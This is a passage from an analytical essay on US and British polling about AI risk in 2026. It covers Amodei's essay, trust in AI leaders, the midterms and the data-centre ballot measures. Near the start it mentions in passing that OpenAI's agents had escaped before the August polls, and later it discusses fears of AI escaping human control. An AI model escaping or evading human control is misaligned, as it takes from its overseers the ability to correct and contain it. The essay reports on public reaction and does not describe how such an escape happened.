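| 28–31 August | YouGov asks about the risks of harm from AI |
| Second week of September | Researcher resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay |
| 13–15 September | *Politico* and Public First poll |
| 17–20 September | Reuters/Ipsos repeats its question |
| 18–21 September | YouGov asks how serious the risks of AI are |
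| 30 September | Quinnipiac publishes its second poll of the year on AI |

OpenAI's agents had escaped before the August polls, so the incident was not a complete surprise. But most people in Engagious' August groups had not heard about it, so the earlier polls probably missed most of its effect.

### Polls that repeated a question

Opinion moved little on the questions with national figures from both before and after the warnings. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans in September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If August's margin was similar, the margin on the change was about 4 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The "new high" is a high only since March, when Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question.

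In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good moved slightly the other way, from 55% in March to 53% in September, a change well within the range of chance. The polls were six months apart, so the share could have fallen over the summer and risen again in September. Their similar results are therefore weaker evidence about one week's news than similar results three weeks apart would be.

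YouGov's polls for *The Economist* are closer together in time. YouGov (2026) asked 1,592 American citizens about the risks of harm from AI two weeks before Amodei's essay, and YouGov asked Americans again how serious those risks were about a week after it. By then YouGov was describing concerns as "rising quickly". This need not contradict Reuters/Ipsos or Quinnipiac, because a person who thinks AI is useful today may still come to see its risks as more serious, and only YouGov's question would detect that change.

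Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on society now and on daily life, not about extinction. These two results are therefore good evidence that the warnings did not turn people against AI in general, but much weaker evidence that nobody became more afraid of extinction. YouGov does ask about the end of the human race, but its comparison by ideology goes back to 2023, so the large rise among liberals could have happened at any time since then.

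The Reuters/Ipsos poll is more useful than most others because it measured exposure to the warnings. It found that 69% of Americans had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. If all the newly negative people came from this group, the 3-point rise would mean that about one in 23 of them had changed their minds. Even a 7-point rise, near the top of what the margin of error allows, would mean only about one in ten. Some people may have become negative while others became less so, which would hide part of the effect, but a large wave of alarm about AI's present effects would have shown up.

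Many people who followed the news apparently had no firm view of AI's impact. While 39% called it negative and 11% called it positive, Reuters reports that the other half were unsure or did not answer. Since 69% had followed the calls for a slowdown, at least 19% of the sample must have followed them without calling AI's impact either positive or negative. Hearing that the industry was alarmed had not been enough to give these people an opinion, let alone make them afraid.

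### Trends that began before September

American opinion had already been worsening for a year or more, so a higher figure in September would not by itself show that the warnings had worked. Gallup (2026) had recorded the trend by May, and also found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. If Quinnipiac's figure had kept rising as fast as it did in the year to March, it would have risen another 5 or 6 points by September. It stayed flat instead, which is a little surprising and gives no sign that the warnings sped up the trend.

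There were other possible causes as well. The United States was approaching midterm elections, and data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, had become a political issue because of their noise and other effects on nearby communities. In October, an ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building more of them, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). Someone angry about a nearby data centre might tell a pollster that AI is bad for society without having heard of Amodei.

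YouGov also reported growing worry in Britain. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after what YouGov called a series of warnings that week. But British anxiety about technology had already been rising for some time. In September, Ipsos (2026) released early results from a survey due out in full at the end of the month. They showed this anxiety at record levels, and Ipsos had collected the answers before most of the warnings appeared.

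Job insecurity is another plausible cause in Britain. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*, published in the summer by a research group at Lancaster University, reports that 54% of British adults were worried about employment, up 13 points in a year. A third thought AI could put their own job at risk, as did nearly half of adults under 50. One in eight employers had made redundancies in the past year, and wages were stagnating. Some workers who told YouGov in September that AI worried them more than before may have been reacting to their employer's finances.

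The earlier British figures also left limited room for a rise. In December 2025 YouGov asked 1,287 adults whether they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, and 75% were. Another 20% were not, so the total could rise by only about 20 points unless people who were unsure also became concerned. The share who were very concerned was 29%, so it could rise much further.

### Opinion after September

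The polls from the following weeks do not suggest that alarm was growing. In the ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll, published on 21 October, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that majorities saw risks in AI and fewer saw benefits.

October's 57% can't be compared directly with the 53% that Quinnipiac found in September, because 13% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, compared with about 1% in October. Among people who chose a side, 62% chose harm in Quinnipiac's March poll, 61% chose harm in its September poll, and about 58% chose "bad" in October. The small fall in October means little, because that poll asked about society instead of daily life. All three results are compatible with opinion that was already negative in the spring and stayed about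 the same.

Roser published his comparison of five American surveys on 16 November. The latest was this October poll, and the other four finished before the September warnings. The agreement he found between them therefore reflects a public that had already turned negative, and it can't show whether the warnings made opinion more negative.

YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that people in Britain were still concerned in late October, six weeks after some of the industry's leaders had discussed slowing down for humanity's sake. Half of them used AI every week. Their most prominent worries were again about privacy and trust, particularly what happens to personal data and whether a chatbot's answers are reliable. Similarly, Britons thought about jobs in 2023 when they heard about extinction. These results don't rule out a lasting rise in worry about survival, but detecting one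 would require repeating the September questions.

### Whether people believed the warnings

People can hear a warning and stay calm because they distrust whoever is giving it. This was possible in September 2026, when many of the warnings came from people who sell AI. In *Politico*'s poll, as reported by Anadolu Agency, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products appear more powerful or important, and about a quarter chose neither.

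Landymore calls the sceptics a "loud minority" and concludes that the public largely believes what AI leaders say. The sceptics are a minority, but "largely" is too strong when only about half of the public thinks the leaders are sincere. Public First also began polling the day after Amodei's essay appeared, so some respondents may have had little time to think about his motives.

The argument that the warnings are marketing is partly that they make the product sound powerful. A machine that could end civilisation must be extraordinarily capable, and an investor who hears this may conclude that it could also make a lot of money. An executive who talks about extinction may also seem more responsible than his rivals and have more influence when governments write the rules. The companies also keep building the systems they warn about, which is hard to reconcile with believing that these systems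 could kill everyone.

The main reply is that some people made sacrifices to give these warnings, including the researcher who gave up his job at Anthropic. He had every reason to call the company's warnings a sales pitch if he thought they were one, but he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". That is better evidence of sincerity than a chief executive's statements about himself. Some employees who stayed were worried too. Reuters reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next decade at more than 10%.

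Amodei's essay is weaker evidence, since he asked the leading companies to slow down together. A joint slowdown would let each company save money without losing ground to the others, so the proposal could be self-interested. But it also makes sense if Amodei is sincere, because slowing down alone might only hand the lead to someone less careful. The companies' leaders may keep building because they believe that AI is dangerous but safer in their hands, which would be convenient for them but not dishonest. A warning can easily be both sincere and useful as marketing, but people answering *Politico*'s question had to choose one.

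People can also think that AI leaders mean what they say without trusting them. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Only 3% trusted them a lot. If *Politico*'s results apply to the same public, roughly a quarter of Americans or more must think that AI leaders are sincere and still distrust them. This is reasonable, since someone can believe a warning and not want the person who gave it to be in charge. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants either.

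According to Slovic's work on radiation, distrust of those in charge tends to make a risk seem larger. So the companies' poor reputation could make their warnings more frightening to people who think the warnings are sincere, and less frightening to people who think they are a trick. An average would combine these reactions and may hide both.

Not everyone who thought the leaders were sincere thought the danger was great. In *Politico*'s poll, about half of respondents thought the leaders were sincere, but only 37% called the risk that AI could destroy humanity significant or almost certain. At least roughly 13% of respondents must therefore have thought the leaders were sincere but rated the risk as moderate or lower. Some of them may think the leaders are honest but mistaken, as many AI researchers thought Musk was in 2017.

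### President Trump's dismissal

Anadolu Agency reports that President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings of an existential risk and continued to treat AI development as an economic and technological priority. Members of both parties in Washington were nevertheless debating how to add safeguards without falling behind China. The public therefore heard the industry's leaders describe a grave danger while the president said there was little to fear.

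Most of Trump's voters did not share his view. Of those who voted for him in 2024, 60% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. That gap is small for a question on which a president has taken a side. The 17% who thought it almost certain that AI could do so were split evenly between Trump and Harris voters.

YouGov found a much wider gap the following weekend, when Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. Some of the difference comes from the questions, since *Politico*'s figures include people who chose the mild answer "moderate" and YouGov's include only those who chose the strongest answer. Republicans may be nearly as likely as Democrats to admit that AI could be dangerous but less likely to feel strongly about it. We would expect this pattern if their party's leader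 had told them not to worry and they only half believed him.

Other explanations fit just as well. Republicans were already less worried than Democrats in Quinnipiac's March poll, six months before these warnings, and Kahan's theory would predict such a gap whatever the president said. Kasperson and colleagues would even expect the public quarrel between Trump and the AI companies to make people who were already afraid more afraid. Measuring Trump's influence would have required polling the same Republicans before and after they heard him dismiss the warnings, but *Politico*'s poll questioned its respondents only once.

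## Whether worry changes priorities, votes and behaviour

Musk expected people to become frightened enough for governments to regulate AI. For that to happen, people would probably have to see AI as a priority as well as fear it, and in 2026 most Americans ranked it low among their concerns.

### How AI ranks among other issues

Few voters who think AI is likely to wipe out humanity rank it among their top issues. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought this but left AI out of their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who thought it and put AI in their top two. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to whether voters gave AI priority.

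The question let voters name only two issues, so a voter who put AI third would look the same as one who never thinks about it. But *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters that used a longer list, and AI still came last of 13 issues, although half of the voters thought it was moving too fast. The poll's sponsor had no obvious reason to want a low ranking, because it was a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had targeted when he ran for Congress in New York.

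More people mention AI when they can name several issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October poll of 1,119 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In it, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

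### AI in the midterm elections

The most visible fight over AI at the midterm elections on 3 November 2026 was about data centres, and pollsters often asked about AI and data centres together. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects several of their results, and *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) cites another from an October NBC News poll. The lowest figure comes from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, whose founder described its findings at a webinar covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

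| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% |
| TrueDot, late October | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| AP Voter Poll, election | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| Gallup, October | Data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote | 30% |
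| AP-NORC, October | AI was among the most important issues in their vote | 35% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |

Most of this range probably comes from differences in the questions. Almost nobody picks AI as the single most important issue, but many people who voted mainly for other reasons will agree that it was a factor. The polling firm TrueDot tested the effect of wording in an experiment that Lundry describes. It asked a random half of its 1,952 voters how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only those who said yes got the follow-up question. In that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably prefer the lower figure,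 but because TrueDot split the sample at random, the difference between the halves is still good evidence that wording affects the answers.

NBC's 56% was also lower than the figures for four other issues in the same exit poll. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90% of voters, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%.

Commentators disagree about whether data centres changed any election results. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard-line positions against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers from the University of Massachusetts suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry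 contributed to their defeat. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But 87% of Democrats opposed one, compared with 62% of Republicans, so this would probably be true even if the issue had changed no votes. Republicans who opposed a local data centre still voted overwhelmingly for their own party.

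Reason argues that data centres did matter, but acknowledges that Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Its explanation is that Democrats could not stand out by opposing data centres because Republicans had also turned against them. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message. President Trump and his party were unpopular on so many other issues that nobody can say how many votes data centres changed.

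### Why people rank a grave risk low

One reason, Jain and a colleague argue, is that the danger from AI stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. The Argument's poll gives this some support, because voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. If Jain is right, a crisis could quickly make AI a priority, much as the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling did for abortion. People may also think the danger is decades away, as some of Rethink Priorities' respondents did in 2023.

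Others feel that they can't do anything about it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota who brought up the killer robots of the *Terminator* films: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Voting may not seem to help either. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll in which 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Someone who is very frightened of AI could reasonably ignore it when choosing between two candidates she trusts equally little, so a low ranking for AI in an election poll is weak evidence that people are calm.

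Others may have told pollsters that extinction was likely without thinking much about it, and they would give AI as low a priority as people who feel helpless do. Most people in Rethink Priorities' survey worried little about AI from day to day, which suggests that weak belief is at least as common as helpless dread.

AI also competes for attention with people's current bills. One in five Americans have cut back on groceries to pay their electricity bill, according to a Consumer Reports survey that Lundry cites. Extinction also competes with other worries about AI. In October, ABC News found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% of human extinction. Theusch's main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

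### What people want done about AI

Few Americans make AI a priority, but most think it is developing too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said so, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. This view was already common before the industry's warnings that month. In February, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% held it and 16% were not sure. Excluding those who were unsure, the figure would have been 75%.

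The policy people favour depends on the options a poll gives them. In September, Quinnipiac University offered four options for the pace of AI development, and 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A CBS News poll that month also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. The communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

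| What people supported or believed | Share | Poll, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI are very or somewhat important | 91% | Quinnipiac |
| Companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% | Quinnipiac |
| Companies should slow down, or stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | Quinnipiac |
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | AP-NORC |
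| Companies should not build superintelligent AI | 58% | Bryson Gillette |
| Companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac |

The polls that found 58% and 30% could both be right. A person who thinks companies are being reckless may oppose superintelligence if she can only support or oppose it, but choose "slow down" when that is available. The April 2023 polls fit this explanation, since between 51% and 61% supported a pause when slowing down wasn't an option. People may also find it easier to reject a superintelligence they have never used than "powerful AI systems", which could include their own chatbot. Campaigners could cite these polls as evidence that most Americans want to ban the most advanced AI, and companies could cite them as evidence that most don't want development to stop.

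The 86% for safety standards is high partly because the only drawback mentioned in the question is slower development, and most people already think AI is moving too fast, so they would hardly see that as a sacrifice. A harder test would be to ask whether people would accept higher prices, or a Chinese lead in AI, in exchange for safety. AP-NORC came closer by asking how important several goals should be for the government. About eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly less than half said this about competing with China. But people rated each goal separately, so nobody had to choose between them.

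Support for rules is not a sign of fear here, just as Britons' wish for government plans was not in 2023. Most people would want safety standards for lifts but would use one without anxiety.

Many Americans who want regulation doubt that the government will provide it. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters wanted new regulations and thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. If their results and Quinnipiac's describe the same public, at least half of Americans want compulsory safety standards and doubt that the government can regulate AI well.

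Trump was not moving in the direction most people wanted. ABC News reports that he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said, after meeting technology leaders in September, that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI. This is evidence that, at least in the short run, fear does not lead to regulation, the last step in Musk's sequence, because a president can ignore a large majority on an issue that decides few votes.

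### Using AI while distrusting it

Americans increasingly use AI while saying they distrust it. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, and the share who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44%. Slight changes in the questions could explain only a small part of these increases. About a quarter of adults use a chatbot every day. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, so at least a fifth of adults both expect this and use chatbots.

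Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she was deeply concerned about AI's effects on children, but she also regularly uses it to create assignments. Labow reports that 10% of adults had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for, while 1% of those Cygnal polled said AI drove their vote.

These people may still be afraid of AI, depending on which risks worry them. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control loses a useful tool and gains no protection by giving up her chatbot. Companies will keep building more powerful systems anyway. Whether people use AI is better evidence of whether they fear for their own privacy or skills, because they can reduce those risks by not using it.

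Some use of AI isn't a free choice. 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work tasks, and some of their employers probably expect it. The 60% of adults who read AI summaries at the top of search results may be reading whatever appears first. Voluntary and intimate uses are better evidence of how people feel about AI, and they are much rarer: 10% of adults turn to chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. But people may avoid these uses because they have friends to talk to or find the idea silly, so the low figures don't show that people are afraid of AI.

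### Protests, petitions and votes against data centres

Protests against AI itself seem to have been small. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) has a photograph of a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. If 30% of American adults, or roughly 80 million people, want companies to stop developing powerful AI for now, one in a thousand of them would make a crowd of 80,000. But most people never demonstrate about anything, so small protests don't show that the public is calm.

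Americans have taken much more action against data centres. In February 2026, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for them. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot, and voters overturned each one by about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart over the summer. Lundry counted 47 local measures on data centres in ten states, with roughly 260,000 votes cast. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them and received 73% of the votes. (Other counts put the total at 41, probably because they define or group the measures differently.)

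People mostly give reasons other than fear of AI for opposing data centres. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about them, 23% named higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Fox Business' *Voters reject data center expansion across US* (2026) reports that supporters of the measures were concerned about energy bills, land use and the economic impact of AI development. These reasons matter because collecting signatures takes more effort than answering a poll, so the campaigns would be strong evidence for Musk's prediction if fear of AI had caused them.

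OpenAI might prefer a survey that attributes the opposition to electricity bills rather than to AI, but University of Massachusetts researchers heard similar complaints when they let people explain their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo reports that 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage and 15% mentioned quality of life, including noise and ugly buildings.

Where people oppose data centres is also a clue to their motives. An AI system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous to New Jersey if it ran on computers in Texas, so people who object to AI itself should object to data centres everywhere. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters in which 40% opposed data centres nationally, 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. So at least 25% of voters, or nearly four in ten of the local opponents, opposed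 a data centre in their town without opposing them nationally. Fear of AI is unlikely to be their main reason. The other local opponents may fear AI, or they may dislike what data centres do to the environment and the national electricity supply. Opposition to new data centres in general was higher in the October poll by ABC News and its partners.

Environmental worry may also inflate the concern measured by polls about AI in general. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

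Electricity bills don't explain all of the opposition either. If they did, offers of money should win over many opponents, but Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that Trump's "data center dividend" appears to have backfired. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said their vote was affected by politicians not listening, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the webinar Mills covered that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". They fear losing control of their own lives and communities rather than of a machine. At the same event, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily linked voters' frustration to their long-standing distrust of social media companies, and thought AI executives' warnings had made them more anxious.

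Some people who fear AI probably voted against data centres because they had no other way to vote against AI. Lundry similarly argues that people worried about the cost of living can't vote on grocery prices, so they vote against a data centre they expect to raise their bills. None of these ballots was about superintelligence. If 15% of those who voted for restrictions were mainly worried about harms from AI, as in TrueDot's national sample, they cast about 28,000 of the roughly 190,000 votes on that side. Some of them may have been thinking of lost jobs or faked videos rather than superintelligence.
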